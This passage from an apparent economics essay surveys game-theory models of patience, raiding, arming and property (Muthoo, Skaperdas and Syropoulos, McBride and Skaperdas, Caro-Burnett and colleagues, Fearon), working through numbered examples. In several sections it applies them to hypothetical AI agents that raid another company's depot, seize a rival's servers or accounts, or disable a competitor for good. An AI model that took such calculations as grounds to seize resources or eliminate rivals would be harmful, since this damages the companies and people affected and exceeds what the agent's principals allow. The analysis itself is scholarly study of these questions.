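Watching an agent work for months might not reveal its discount rate. Inverse reinforcement learning is a set of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that gets a reward of −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefit that follows. The agent discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per step. Before buying, it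 values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the plan looks worthwhile. Once it has the membership, it values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it would rather go home.

The agent's behavior depends on how it handles this conflict. It might stick to the original plan and exercise. It might buy the membership without foreseeing its change of mind, then go home. Or it might foresee the change and never buy the membership. Its goals and discounting are the same in all three cases.

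Conversely, different agents can behave alike. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.5 also refuses the membership, because it values the plan at −1 − 8 + 7.5 = −1.5. So does a more patient one with a factor of 0.9 that values the benefit at only 15. Someone who saw all three agents refuse couldn't tell which were impatient and which cared little about fitness. Buying the membership and then going home is more revealing, because an exponential discounter with fixed goals would never pay for a plan it would abandon.

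Skalse and Abate prove a general version for agents that usually, but not always, choose the better action. Even an observer who knows how the agent discounts and can watch it forever in one environment can't fully determine its goals. They show that for almost any environment in which each run must end, and for any set of goals, another set would produce exactly the same behaviour. But the two sets would lead to different behaviour if the agent discounted differently, unless the new discounting gave the next step the same weight relative to the present. The problem is harder for an observer who must also work out the discount function.

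If a principal can change an agent's discount factor by editing the prompt, months of records from agents with a factor of 0.9 might not show what they would do at 0.4. An experimenter can learn more by varying the delay while keeping the prize the same, but only if the agent values the prize, and it is doubtful that agents value the hypothetical dollars in questionnaires.

The same problem affects the raid game from the first section. An agent that never raids its neighbour may be patient and fear retaliation. Or it may be impatient but dislike raiding so much that a raid worth 14 feels like 9, which is less than the 10 it gets by leaving its neighbour alone. The two would act the same for years. But if the neighbour announced it was leaving tomorrow, the patient agent would raid it today, and the impatient one still wouldn't.

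### Raiding for a principal

Suppose two companies share an unguarded depot, and each has an AI agent that collects the company's stock every day. Either agent could take the other company's goods. The payoffs are the same as in the raid game, but they go to the companies, and a company that loses goods retaliates through its own agent.

An agent's patience depends on whose future it counts. A company might start a new agent every morning and shut it down at night. If the agent cares only about its own dealings, it would never face retaliation, so its effective discount factor is 0 and it raids. If it cares about the profit of its company, which discounts at 5% a year and expects to use the depot indefinitely, the relevant factor is close to 1 and it should leave the other company's goods alone. An agent that runs for years but cares only about its company's profit should raid on the last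 day before the company closes.

The views differ on what would change the agent's behaviour:

| View | Prompt gives δ = 0.4 per dealing | Session ends today, but the company will stay |
|---|---|---|
| Training makes agents patient | Still refrains | Refrains if its goal is the company's long-run profit |
| Training makes agents short-sighted | Little effect; it looks only to the end of the session | Raids, unless an overseer's approval counts later losses |
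| Patience comes from the prompt and principal | Raids | Refrains if the prompt includes the company's future |
| A steady horizon shows in long tasks | Same as with any other prompt | Depends on whether its usual horizon extends past the session |

If patience comes from the prompt, a company can cause raids by accident. A purchasing manager might set a low discount factor to make the agent close deals quickly, without considering the depot. If the company's real factor is 0.9 per dealing, it loses far more from the raid than it gains. Liang and Xu's results suggest that agents would only partly follow the setting, so some with a factor of 0.4 might still not raid. Their agents bargained and had no chance to steal, so this prediction is untested.

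A company could also order a raid. Patience would give its agent a reason to refuse only if the agent cared about losses that the company was willing to accept. An agent that takes its goals from its principal has no such reason, however high its discount factor. An agent with lasting goals of its own might refuse if retaliation would hinder those goals.

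## The case that patience protects possession

In the basic raid game, two agents who care about the distant future can leave each other's holdings alone once δ reaches 0.5, even if no authority punishes theft. But that game assumes that both players lose when raiding becomes normal. Muthoo's model of the origins of property derives the payoffs from the players' productivity and fighting ability, so it can also show when one of them has nothing to gain from peace.

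### Work without secure property

The model repeats the same two stages forever. Two players first decide how much to work. Then each sees what the other has produced and decides whether to fight for it. If either player fights, player i has a chance p_i of taking all of player j's output, and player j has a chance p_j of taking all of player i's. These chances add up to less than 1, and if neither player succeeds, both keep what they made. Fighting destroys nothing, so the players save nothing by avoiding it, which makes peace harder to sustain.

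A player gains from a fight if its chance of winning times the other's output is more than its chance of losing times its own output. Each player knows this when it decides how much to work. It does all the work of an extra hour but may lose what the hour produces, so it works less than it would if its output were safe.

A simplified version of Muthoo's model gives round numbers. Let L hours of work produce 2√L units of output, and let an hour of leisure always be worth one unit of output. (Muthoo assumes that leisure becomes more valuable as it runs out.) A player's payoff is then the output it ends up with minus the hours it worked.

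If its output is safe, a player works until more work would add less than 1 unit per hour. It stops after one hour, having produced 2 units, for a payoff of 1. If the other player has a chance p_j of taking everything, the player stops after (1 − p_j)² hours and produces 2(1 − p_j) units. With p = 0.4 on both sides, each player works 0.36 hours, produces 1.2 units and has a payoff of 0.84.

These two equal players never fight, because each would risk as much as it could win. They still work little, since a player that worked more would make itself worth attacking. Muthoo attributes the resulting loss to the fear of war.

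### The critical discount factor

To secure property, the players can use a trigger strategy: both work as if their output were safe and neither fights, until a breach returns them to the insecure equilibrium for good. Muthoo shows that player i keeps to this if its discount factor is at least

δ_i = 1 − Δ_i / (p_i [f_j(secure) − f_j(insecure)]).

Here Δ_i is player i's gain per period from secure property, and the f_j terms are the other player's output with and without that security. The denominator is the extra gain from raiding a neighbour that has more to take because it worked as if it were safe.

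The formula comes from the same comparison as in the basic raid game. Respect brings Δ_i more than insecurity in every period, which is worth Δ_i / (1 − δ) today, while a raid brings the bonus once. The formula gives the δ at which these two values are equal.

With p = 0.4 on both sides, secure property raises each player's payoff from 0.84 to 1, so Δ is 0.16. The bonus is 0.4 × (2 − 1.2) = 0.32, and the critical discount factor is 1 − 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. In this example, equal players need a discount factor of 0.5 whatever p is, because Δ is always p² and the bonus is always 2p². Better weapons on both sides increase the temptation to raid and the loss from insecurity in the same proportion.

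Unequal players need different amounts of patience. The table gives each player's payoff without secure property and the discount factor that player needs. With secure property, each player's payoff is 1 in every case.

| Chances of winning (stronger, weaker) | Insecure payoffs (stronger, weaker) | Stronger player needs | Weaker player needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4 | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
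| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.97, 0.78 | 0.906 | respects at any δ |
| 0.4, 0.25 | 1.04, 0.74 | no δ is enough | respects at any δ |
| 0.7, 0.25 | 0.98, 0.47 | 0.982 | respects at any δ |

With chances of 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger player gains only 0.03 per period from secure property. A raid would bring it 1.29 instead of 1, so it needs nearly ten later periods of gains to make up for the 0.29 it gives up by not raiding. The weaker player has no incentive to raid. It would get only 0.96 even in the period of the raid, because it would probably lose more than it took.

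### Are such discount factors plausible?

Muthoo points out that, by the folk theorem, secure property could be an equilibrium whatever the players' strengths and skills if they were infinitely patient. He finds negligible discounting "not particularly plausible", so he works out critical values for less patient players instead of relying on this result.

The objection is reasonable for people. One period in the model is the time it takes to produce something and then be at risk of losing it, which for a farmer could be a year. At chances of 0.4 and 0.3, the stronger player would then have to discount at less than about 10% a year to refrain from raiding. People in the Danish studies discounted at 25% or more, and a stronger neighbour that impatient would raid.

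A stronger agent that discounts at 5% a year has a yearly factor of 0.95 and would leave the weaker agent's harvest alone. If trained agents turn out to have rates that low, Muthoo's objection is much weaker, and weaker still if they also produce things quickly. With a one-day production cycle, the stronger agent would leave the harvest alone even at a discount rate of about 3,600% a year. As in the basic raid game, a low discount rate matters most for possessions that take a long time to build, such as a data centre or a research programme.

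The chance of meeting again still matters. Suppose the cycle is a year and there is a 5% chance each year that the two never deal with each other again. The agent with the 5% discount rate then has an effective discount factor of 0.904, just below the 0.906 it needs to refrain from raiding. An agent with no time preference has a factor of 0.95 and still refrains. When the stronger player gains this little from peace, a small difference in pure time preference can decide whether it raids.

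### When the stronger player prefers disorder

With chances of 0.4 and 0.25, the stronger player does slightly better without property, getting 1.04 instead of 1. Its gain from security, Δ, is therefore negative, and the formula gives a critical discount factor of 1.13, which no agent can have. The trigger strategy threatens a return to insecurity, which this player would welcome. Making the player more patient doesn't help, because it would only care more about a future without property, which it prefers.

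Muthoo finds that life without property is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off with secure possessions, only when the players have similar fighting and productive skills. He therefore rejects the common view that it is one in general. The basic raid game also covers only the case of similar skills, since its two agents are identical.

A harsher threat can prevent raids where the trigger strategy fails. Suppose that after any raid both players stop working for one period, ready to fight over anything the other produces, and then return to peaceful work. If either player breaks the stoppage, the stoppage lasts another period. The stronger player would get 1.36 in the period of the raid and nothing in the next, instead of 1 in each. With a discount factor of at least 0.36, it gains nothing by raiding.

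The stronger player must also be willing to stay idle during the stoppage. If it worked during that period, its expected payoff would be 0.56, because the weaker player would have a 0.25 chance of taking its output. But it would then face another idle period instead of earning 1. The stronger player accepts the stoppage if its discount factor is at least 0.56, and the weaker player accepts it if its own is at least 0.36. Patient players can therefore secure property at these strengths after all.

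Patience can make up for large differences in strength in this way. If the weaker player's chance of winning is only 0.05, the stronger one needs a discount factor of about 0.90 to accept the stoppage, and at 0.01 it needs about 0.98. Only a neighbour that could take nothing would have no threat. But the plan requires more of the players than the trigger strategy does. They have to agree on what counts as a raid, when the stoppage ends and what happens if someone breaks it, and the stronger player has to believe that the weaker one will really give up a period's work.

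Muthoo also derives a lower bound on the discount factor, below which no strategy can keep property secure. With chances of 0.4 and 0.25, the bound is about 0.45, so an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 would raid no matter what its neighbour threatened.

### Changes in strength and productivity

A player doesn't always become more dangerous as it grows stronger. In the last row of the table, the stronger player wins with probability 0.7, and the trigger strategy works again at a discount factor of 0.982. This is because the weaker player now works only 0.09 hours and produces 0.6 units instead of 2, which leaves little for the stronger player to take. The stronger player would do slightly better if the weaker one felt safe enough to work, and it would also be certain to keep its own output.

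Muthoo concludes that a gain in fighting skill can make property more secure if it goes to a strong player, and less secure if it goes to a weak one. The effect of a weak player's gain depends on which player is closer to raiding. Suppose the stronger player has a discount factor of 0.95 and the weaker one 0.3. At chances of 0.4 and 0.3, both respect property. If the weaker player's chance rises to 0.4, it needs a factor of 0.5 to keep respecting property, so it starts to raid. But if both players had a factor of 0.6, the same change would make property secure, because the stronger player would need a factor of only 0.5 instead of 0.906.

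As a player becomes more productive, it is more willing to respect property, but its neighbour becomes less willing because there is more to take. If each player has a 0.4 chance of winning, and one produces 2.4 units when its output is safe while the other produces 2, the less productive player needs a discount factor of 0.83, up from 0.5 when both produce 2. Once its neighbour's secure output reaches about 2.67, the less productive player gains nothing from property. An agreement between two agents that improve at different speeds could therefore break down without either becoming less patient.

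### Paying for peace

Muthoo's remedy for unequal players is to agree before the first period that one will hand over some of its output in each period and that neither will fight. No court enforces the agreement, so either player can break it at any time. If one does, both return to the insecure equilibrium.

Such an agreement depends on the players' combined gain from security, not on each player's own gain. With chances of 0.4 and 0.25, their payoffs add up to 2 with secure property and about 1.78 without it, and the difference of 0.22 is enough to compensate the stronger player for giving up raids. In the simplified example, Muthoo's condition for an agreement reduces to a discount factor of at least 0.5, however unequal the players are. With chances of 0.4 and 0.3, a payment therefore lowers the required discount factor from 0.906 to 0.5.

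If the players split the gain evenly, the weaker one pays about 0.154 of its 2 units in each period. The stronger ends up with 1.15 instead of 1.04, and the weaker with 0.85 instead of 0.74. This even split holds if the discount factor is above about 0.65. If the players are less patient, the payment has to be larger, because the stronger one is more tempted to raid. At a discount factor of 0.6, it is about 0.17.

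This looks much like tribute. The weaker player hands over 8% of its output just to avoid being attacked, and the amount depends on how well the stronger player fights. In the basic raid game, tribute took the form of raids that the victim tolerated. Here the victim hands over the tribute in advance and then works a full hour, because it can count on keeping the rest. Both players are better off than they would be without an agreement, but the stronger one gets more than it produces.

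The even split is an assumption about bargaining, and greater patience allows both smaller and larger tributes. At a discount factor of 0.9, any tribute between about 0.07 and 0.25 is self-enforcing. The lower figure is the least that keeps the stronger player from raiding, and the higher one is the most the weaker player would pay rather than risk a raid. At 0.6, the range is only 0.17 to 0.215.

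In *Predatory equilibria*, Wittenberg reaches a similar conclusion about lasting one-way transfers, such as those from peasants to a feudal lord. Two players in the model divide their resources between producing and claiming a share of what both have produced. Repeated dealings can make outcomes more cooperative, but Wittenberg notes that they may also raise the transfers. A patient pair might waste less on fighting while one side still takes much of what the other makes.

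### An owner and an encroacher

Payments can also affect how much an owner builds. In *Incomplete Property Rights and Overinvestment*, Amegashie (2009) considers an owner that invests in an asset and an encroacher that wants it. In a single encounter, both spend effort competing for the asset, and the owner protects itself by having less worth stealing. Amegashie cites the example, from earlier work, of people dehorning rhinoceroses to make them less valuable to poachers.

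In his numerical example, an investment of x creates an asset worth 2√x in each period. A secure owner would invest 1, while an owner expecting a contest invests only 0.0625. That owner nets 0.0625 per period, and the encroacher expects 0.125.

When the two deal with each other repeatedly, the owner pays the encroacher 30% of the asset's value in each period, and the encroacher leaves the asset alone. If the encroacher breaks its word, it keeps that period's payment and takes the whole value of the undefended asset, but from then on it gets only 0.125 per period. The table gives the discount factor at which it would keep its word.

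| Investment | Value of the asset | Payment | Encroacher needs | Owner clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 1.40 | 0.42 | 0.826 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.808 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 2.45 | 0.73 | 0.801 | 0.21 |

A larger investment makes theft more tempting, but it also raises every later payment, while the encroacher's fallback payoff stays at 0.125. The encroacher therefore needs slightly less patience to leave a more valuable asset alone. With a discount factor of 0.8006, it would seize the asset if the owner invested 1, but not if the owner invested 1.5. The owner invests 1.5, more than it would with full legal protection, because it is still better off than in a contest.

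The effect occurs in the model, but only over a narrow range of discount factors. At 0.826 or more, the owner can invest 0.49, the amount it prefers because it keeps only 70% of the value. Below about 0.798, avoiding a contest takes so much investment that the owner prefers the contest. It invests more than a secure owner only at discount factors between roughly 0.798 and 0.808.

Overinvestment also depends on the payment being a share of the asset's value. Amegashie finds that an owner who can offer a fixed sum never invests more than a secure owner would. A more patient encroacher then accepts a smaller payment. With an investment of 1, the payment that keeps it from seizing the asset is about 0.63 at a discount factor of 0.8, 0.23 at 0.95 and 0.15 at 0.99. The payment never falls below 0.125, which the encroacher could get by fighting. Patience therefore protects the owner from seizure,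 but the owner must still pay something as long as the encroacher is able to fight.

The model assumes that the owner always honours its side, which is easy to justify because the owner pays first. Under this assumption, only the encroacher's patience matters. An agent that wants to know whether its holdings are safe therefore has to judge its neighbours' patience rather than its own.

### Fewer arms, but rarely none

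So far the players' chances of winning have been fixed. If they can buy weapons, even a peace without raids may use up a lot of resources, because each side has to arm to deter the other. Garfinkel (1990), in *Arming as a Strategic Investment in a Cooperative Equilibrium*, studied nations that choose between consumption, peaceful investment and military spending. When they deal with each other repeatedly, threats and punishments generally do not support disarmament. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe this line of research as showing that repeated dealings can support norms of lower spending on guns, which leave more resources for production.

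A later model shows how patience could reduce arming. Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *Why Does the Folk Theorem Do Not Seem to Work*, let two countries divide a resource in each period according to their shares of the total arms. If the resource is worth 100 and they meet once, each spends 25 on arms and clears 25. If neither arms, each gets 50, but a country that secretly bought a single gun could claim nearly all 100. With a trigger strategy, unarmed peace holds when

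50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 25δ / (1 − δ),

which means a discount factor of at least 2/3. The example in the first section, where two agents chose between output and arms, gives the same threshold.

Less patient countries still gain from repeated dealings. At a discount factor of 0.5, each spends about 2.8 on arms instead of 25 and nets 47.2. This small arsenal is enough because it stops the other country from taking everything with a single gun. At 0.6, arms spending falls to about 0.5. In this model, military spending falls smoothly to zero as patience increases.

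That is more optimistic than Garfinkel's result, but it depends partly on the resource having a constant value. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also let the value vary from period to period. Suppose it is 150 or 50 with equal chances, keeping the average at 100. Cheating is most tempting when the resource is worth 150, so complete disarmament now needs a discount factor of at least 0.75. Between about 0.54 and 0.75, the countries disarm in poor periods and arm in rich ones. At 0.6, each spends about 3.9 on arms when the resource is worth 150 and nothing when it is worth 50.

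Garfinkel likewise found that ups and downs in the economy can cause ups and downs in military spending. As Garfinkel and Skaperdas summarize her results, higher average resources widen the range of arrangements that nations can sustain, and greater variation around the same average narrows it. For agents with no one to enforce their agreements, a sudden windfall could be the most dangerous moment in an otherwise stable peace, and a small stock of weapons might help keep that peace stable.

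Caro-Burnett and colleagues ask why unarmed peace is so rare between states. States last a long time, deal with few rivals and employ people to plan ahead, so they should be well placed to keep such a peace if patience were enough. Part of their answer is that a winner may be able to eliminate its rival. The payments, stoppages and trigger strategies described above work only if the victim can still respond.

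## The case that patience makes raiding more attractive

A successful raid may leave the raider stronger and the victim weaker, or remove the victim altogether. The raider then keeps gaining for as long as its advantage lasts, so a more patient raider values victory more. Several economists have argued since the 1990s that patience, which usually discourages raiding, can therefore encourage it.

### Arming for a better position

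*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) models two agents over two periods. The "shadow of the future" is how much future dealings weigh in a present choice. Each agent divides its resources between production and arms, and the better-armed agent gets a larger share of their joint output. An agent's payoff in the first period determines its resources in the second, so a larger share in the first period also gives it more to spend in the second.

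In this model, agents waste more of their resources when they value the future more. They also waste more when they start with more resources, when those resources could grow faster, and when fighting is more effective. Faster growth works like patience because a unit won today then brings in more tomorrow.

The result depends on whether extra resources bring a lasting advantage. They don't in the pot example from the first section, where two agents with 10 units each put 5 into arms. Suppose one agent enters a later period with 7 units and the other with 3. In equilibrium each puts 2.5 into arms, and they split the remaining 5 evenly, so the richer agent gets no more than the poorer one. Winning a larger share in one period therefore doesn't help an agent in the next, while arming leaves both with less. If each agent's first-period payoff becomes its second-period resources, and it weighs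 both periods equally, it puts 4 units into arms in the first period instead of 5.

Patience therefore reduces arming in that example. In Skaperdas and Syropoulos's model, an agent's share depends on the difference between the two arsenals rather than their ratio, which lets the richer agent stay ahead.

### A war that saves on later arms

*Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) explains why two identical, fully informed agents might fight even though they could divide the goods peacefully. Its model also has two periods. Once both agents have armed, they either split the pot or fight over it, and only a fraction φ of the pot survives a fight. Each agent's resources in the second period are γ times what it got in the first. The loser of a fight has nothing left to compete with, so the winner doesn't need to arm again, whereas two agents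 that settled do.

Suppose the pot is 10, φ is 0.9 and γ is 1. If the agents settle, each gets 5 now. In the second period each spends about 2.37 of its 5 units on arms and ends up with 2.63, for a total of 7.63. If they fight, each has an even chance of getting 9 now and another 9 in the second period, which is worth 9 on average. Fighting destroys a tenth of the pot, but each agent still expects more from it than from settling because the winner doesn't have to arm again.

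In general, both agents prefer war when

φ(1 + γ) > 1 + γ / (1 + φ).

If 90% of the pot survives a war (φ = 0.9), agents fight only when γ is above about 0.27. The threshold rises to about 0.82 with φ = 0.8 and about 2.7 with φ = 0.7. The discount factor acts like γ because it also multiplies everything that happens in the second period. If γ is 1 and war destroys 10% of the pot, agents with a discount factor below about 0.27 settle and more patient ones fight. If war destroys 30%, even very patient agents settle unless their resources also grow enough. With γ = 3, they fight only if their discount factor is above about 0.9.

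When less than about 62% of the pot survives a war, agents never prefer war, however much they care about the future. The winner would start the second period with so little that it would have done better by settling and arming again.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) extended the argument to dealings with no fixed end. Two agents compete for a prize in every period, and both must spend resources on arms whether they settle or fight. War destroys part of that period's prize, but the winner gets the whole prize in every later period.

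Suppose the prize is 100, war destroys 20 of it and each agent spends 10 on arms. An agent that settles gets 40 per period, half the prize minus its arms spending. One that fights expects 30 in the period of the war, an even chance of 80 minus 10 for arms. After that it expects 50 per period, an even chance of 100 with no spending on arms. War therefore lowers each agent's expected payoff by 10 now and raises it by 10 in every later period, so both prefer war when the discount factor δ is above 0.5. In the basic raid game, agents could respect each other's possessions above the same threshold.

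Payments between the agents can't prevent war. At δ = 0.9, they expect a combined 960 from war and 800 from settlement, so no division of the 800 satisfies both. An agreement to disarm would be better for them than war or settlement, but nobody can enforce it, and an agent that breaks it and eliminates the other faces no punishment. McBride and Skaperdas contrast this with the older explanation that a declining power attacks before its rival grows too strong. In their model, war can start between identical sides, neither of which is declining.

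The winner might still need arms against others. If it has to keep spending 10 on them in every later period, the critical discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Patience still makes raiding more attractive, because the loser's arms spending ends.

Under the weights from the first section, an agent that deals with its neighbour every day would go to war at a cost of up to about 7,300 days of arms spending if its discount rate is 5% a year, and up to about 105 days if the rate is 345%. But an agent has little reason to remove a neighbour that will probably leave tomorrow anyway.

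McBride and Skaperdas think this could explain some long wars. Civil wars since the Second World War have lasted more than seven years on average, by which time both sides should know each other's strength and the cost of fighting. People in ethnic and religious conflicts often care deeply about their group's future or their own salvation. These cases fit the theory, but they might also fit theories in which leaders gain personally from war. It is also hard to measure how patient the leaders were.

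### Fighting in the laboratory

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction in a laboratory. Subjects chose between a certain payoff from settling and the uncertain outcome of a conflict. The game then continued with a fixed probability, which took the place of a discount factor. Researchers had used the same method to test whether longer games make people cooperate. In this experiment, people chose conflict more often when the game was more likely to continue. The difference was clearest when compared with a game that was certain to end after one round. McBride and Skaperdas note that an earlier experiment, in which one side was losing strength, had results in the same direction.

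The experiment supports the claim that people respond to this incentive when it exists. It doesn't show how often the incentive exists, because the experimenters set the arms spending and the rule that losers left the game. It also tested only one of the two readings of the discount factor, the chance that the game continues. Subjects didn't have to wait long for their money, so their own time preference played little part.

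Smith, Houser and colleagues, in *The Costs of Conflict*, built on this experiment but let subjects choose how many arms to buy. They objected that earlier models treat a fight with fists as being as destructive as a fight with tanks. In one set of treatments, conflict destroyed a fixed part of the resource. In another, it destroyed more when subjects had bought more arms, and cooperation was nearly a third higher than in the first set. When arms were cheaper, subjects bought more of them and cooperated more.

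Smith and colleagues also assume that what a war destroys stays destroyed, whereas McBride and Skaperdas let the full prize return in the next period. Suppose again that the prize is 100, each side spends 10 on arms and war destroys a fifth of the prize, this time for good. War then lowers each side's expected share by 10 in every round but saves it 10 on arms only in the rounds after the first, so peace is better however many rounds remain. If each side spends 12 on arms, war becomes better once there are at least seven rounds. Longer dealings still favour conflict in the models of Smith and colleagues, but even an unlimited future doesn't guarantee it when the damage is permanent.

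### Removing a rival for good or for a time

In a September 2025 revision, retitled *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, Caro-Burnett and colleagues add elimination to the repeated arming game from the previous section. After seeing each other's arms, the two countries can now fight instead of dividing the resource, but fighting destroys part of it. In some periods, chosen at random, the winner of a fight can eliminate the loser at a fixed cost, and both countries know at the start of each period whether elimination is possible. Caro-Burnett and colleagues assume that diplomacy always finds the best outcome the countries can sustain, so no war in the model results from a blunder or misunderstanding.

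Suppose the resource is worth 100 per period, war destroys a tenth of it, and elimination costs 200 and becomes possible in one period out of ten. If elimination is permanent, their conditions give these outcomes:

| Discount factor | Best outcome the countries can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.59 | Peace, with some arms in every period |
| 0.59 to 0.76 | Peace without arms |
| 0.76 to 0.89 | Peace, with arms only when elimination is possible |
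| Above 0.89 | Peace until elimination is possible, then war |

When neither country has arms, one that secretly buys a single gun is almost certain to win a war. If it can eliminate its rival, it loses 110 now (90 minus the cost of 200) and gets 100 in every later period. At δ = 0.7, war is worth about 123, less than the 167 it would get from sharing the resource in peace. At δ = 0.9, war is worth 790 and peace is worth 500.

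Arms can prevent this up to a point, because a surprise attack is less likely to succeed against an armed rival. Whenever elimination is possible, each country needs about 1.7 units of arms to keep the peace at δ = 0.8 and about 14 at δ = 0.85. Above 0.89, no amount of arms is enough. At δ = 0.95, each country spends almost 450 on arms in the period of the war, more than four times the value of the resource in that period, because the winner keeps the resource for good.

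Caro-Burnett and colleagues prove that if elimination is permanent, war becomes unavoidable as the discount factor δ approaches 1. A higher cost of elimination only means that countries must be more patient before this happens. Raising the cost from 200 to 1,000 in the example lets unarmed peace hold up to a δ of about 0.95 instead of 0.76. As δ approaches 1, each country's average payoff approaches 25 per period, compared with 50 in an unarmed peace. That is no more than each would earn if they met only once and divided the resource according to their arms.

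Patience has a different effect when elimination is only temporary. Caro-Burnett and colleagues mention Napoleon's return from Elba and the rebuilding of Iraq's army after the 1991 Gulf War as cases in which a defeated side recovered. If the loser will eventually return, victory brings a limited number of good periods followed by endless retaliation. A very patient country cares more about the retaliation, so unarmed peace becomes possible again as δ approaches 1.

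In the same example, suppose a defeated country has a 2% chance of returning in each period, so it stays away for about 50 periods on average. Unarmed peace is then possible at discount factors between 0.59 and about 0.78, and again above about 0.99. Between about 0.78 and 0.99, the countries have to arm or fight. Fighting leads to a cycle in which they live in peace until an opportunity comes, then one defeats the other and holds the resource alone until the loser returns.

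When chances to eliminate a rival are frequent and use few resources compared with the stakes, unarmed peace among patient agents requires a discount rate below about half the rate at which losers return. An agent that discounts at 5% a year would leave a rival alone if it expected the rival to return within about ten years of a defeat. At 345% a year, it would leave the rival alone only if it expected the rival back in less than two months.

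How long a defeated AI agent stays out of competition could depend on backups. If its company can restore it within a day and still has the equipment it needs, disabling it gains the raider little. If the raider has also captured the servers and the money to replace them, a backup isn't enough to bring back a competitor.

A rise in arms can therefore be preparation for war or, as in the previous section, a way to keep the peace when the resource is unusually valuable.

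### Patience in bargaining

Patience can also prolong a dispute between agents that both want peace. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) argues that states have to agree on the terms of cooperation before they can enforce them. In the first stage of Fearon's model, two agreements are possible, each better for one side. Each side waits for the other to concede, and both go without the benefits of cooperation in the meantime. In the second stage they carry out the agreement, and each is tempted to cheat, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

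Patience helps in the second stage. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 per year, and the agreement gives 0.6 to one side and 0.4 to the other. A cheater gets 1.5 per year until the other side notices, and after that both lose 0.1 per year for good. If cheating takes a year to detect, the side with 0.4 keeps its word only if its discount rate is below about 37% a year. If the split is 0.9 and 0.1, the side with 0.1 needs a rate below about 13%. Patient states can therefore enforce more unequal agreements, which also gives them more to argue about. At rates between 13% and 37%, only the first agreement can last, so there is nothing to gain by holding out for the second.

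In the first stage, patience makes both sides hold out longer. A patient state loses less by waiting, and it places more value on a better agreement that lasts for decades. If each side wants the agreement that gives it 0.6 of the gains and the other side 0.4, and each loses 0.1 per year while they wait, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 0.2 divided by the yearly discount rate. The delay is one year at a rate of 20%, four years at 5% and twenty years at 1%.

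The longer delay doesn't make the dispute any worse for the states by their own valuation. In equilibrium, a state still holding out expects as much as it would get by conceding at once. In this example, that is worth 0.4 per year to each side, compared with an average of 0.5 if they had agreed immediately. The loss is one fifth at any discount rate. The longer delay would matter more to anyone who suffers from the dispute and doesn't discount it the same way.

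For property, the argument applies to disputes over where the boundary lies. Two agents might both prefer respecting each other's property to raiding it, but disagree about which of them owns a warehouse. They raid each other until they agree, and the more patient they are, the longer this could go on, even if both would respect the boundary once they settled it.

This result depends on there being only two possible agreements. If two agents could divide the warehouse in any proportion and knew everything about each other, they would agree on the first offer in the standard bargaining model described in the section on prompts. Fearon also considers states that don't know each other's costs. If one side must get all the gains, and each side's yearly cost of waiting is between 1 and 2, a state with a cost of 1.5 and a discount rate of 5% holds out for up to about 8 years, and one with a cost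 of 1.1 holds out for up to about 34. These delays are also inversely proportional to the discount rate.

Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperation will last only a limited time, because a better deal is then worth less. Two agents that expect to share a depot for a month would therefore have less reason to hold out for better terms than two that expect to share it for years.

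### What a raid takes

The main reply to the models of war and elimination is that they apply only when a fight changes the agents' later strength. In Muthoo's model, every period starts from the same position whatever happened before, and patience can protect property. McBride and Skaperdas accept the distinction, saying that their result contrasts with the folk theorem but does not contradict it. Caro-Burnett and colleagues get both results from one model by changing whether a winner can eliminate its rival. The disagreement is over whether a raid takes only what the victim produced this period or also its capacity to compete.

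A small change to the basic raid game shows how the answer affects the value of patience. Suppose a raid on a peaceful neighbour has some chance of permanently disabling it. If it does, the raider takes over what the neighbour used for production and gets 14 in every later period. If it doesn't, the two raid each other from then on and get 6 each, as before. The table gives the present value of each choice.

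| Discount factor | Respect | Raid, 40% chance of disabling | Raid, 60% chance of disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 20.1 | 21.2 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 96.8 | 111.2 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 924.8 | 1,083.2 |

An impatient agent raids whether the chance of disabling the neighbour is 40% or 60%. A patient agent refrains at 40%, and the more patient it is, the more it would lose by raiding. At 60% it raids, and its gain from raiding grows with its patience. The turning point is 50%, where a raid leaves the agent with an average of 10 in later periods, the same as respect. Above 50%, raiding is better however patient the agent is. Below 50%, respect requires more patience as the chance of disabling the neighbour rises. The agent's δ has to be at least 0.5 if the chance is zero, 0.67 if it is 25% and 0.83 if it is 40%.

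Trade can also change the effect of patience. Hausken's *Exchange, raiding, and the shadow of the future* (2008) revisits the two-period problem with two agents that each produce a different good, want both goods, and can trade as well as raid. As the future becomes more important, they raid less in the first period relative to the second. Hausken attributes this reversal of some of Skaperdas and Syropoulos's results to trade.

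But in the main version of the model, Hausken also made an agent's later resources depend on what it produced in the first period, not on what it seized. Arming then reduces an agent's later strength, and stolen goods don't restore it. That alone could make a patient agent raid less at first. Hausken reports similar results when later resources depend on everything an agent gained, including stolen goods, which is some evidence that trade matters too. The finding is about when agents raid, so it doesn't show that patient agents raid less overall.

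Whether patience makes raiding more attractive to AI agents may depend on the kind of property at stake. An agent that takes a day's stock from a shared depot leaves the other company able to retaliate tomorrow. An agent that takes over the servers its rival runs on, or the accounts that pay for them, may face no retaliation. A large stockpile could fall in either group. If the raider uses it up, the victim can rebuild and respond, but if the raider spends it on weapons or computing power, it also gains an advantage in every later contest.

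## What respect for possession needs besides patience

Two very patient agents that deal with each other every day could still raid each other forever, even if neither can eliminate the other and both would do better in peace.

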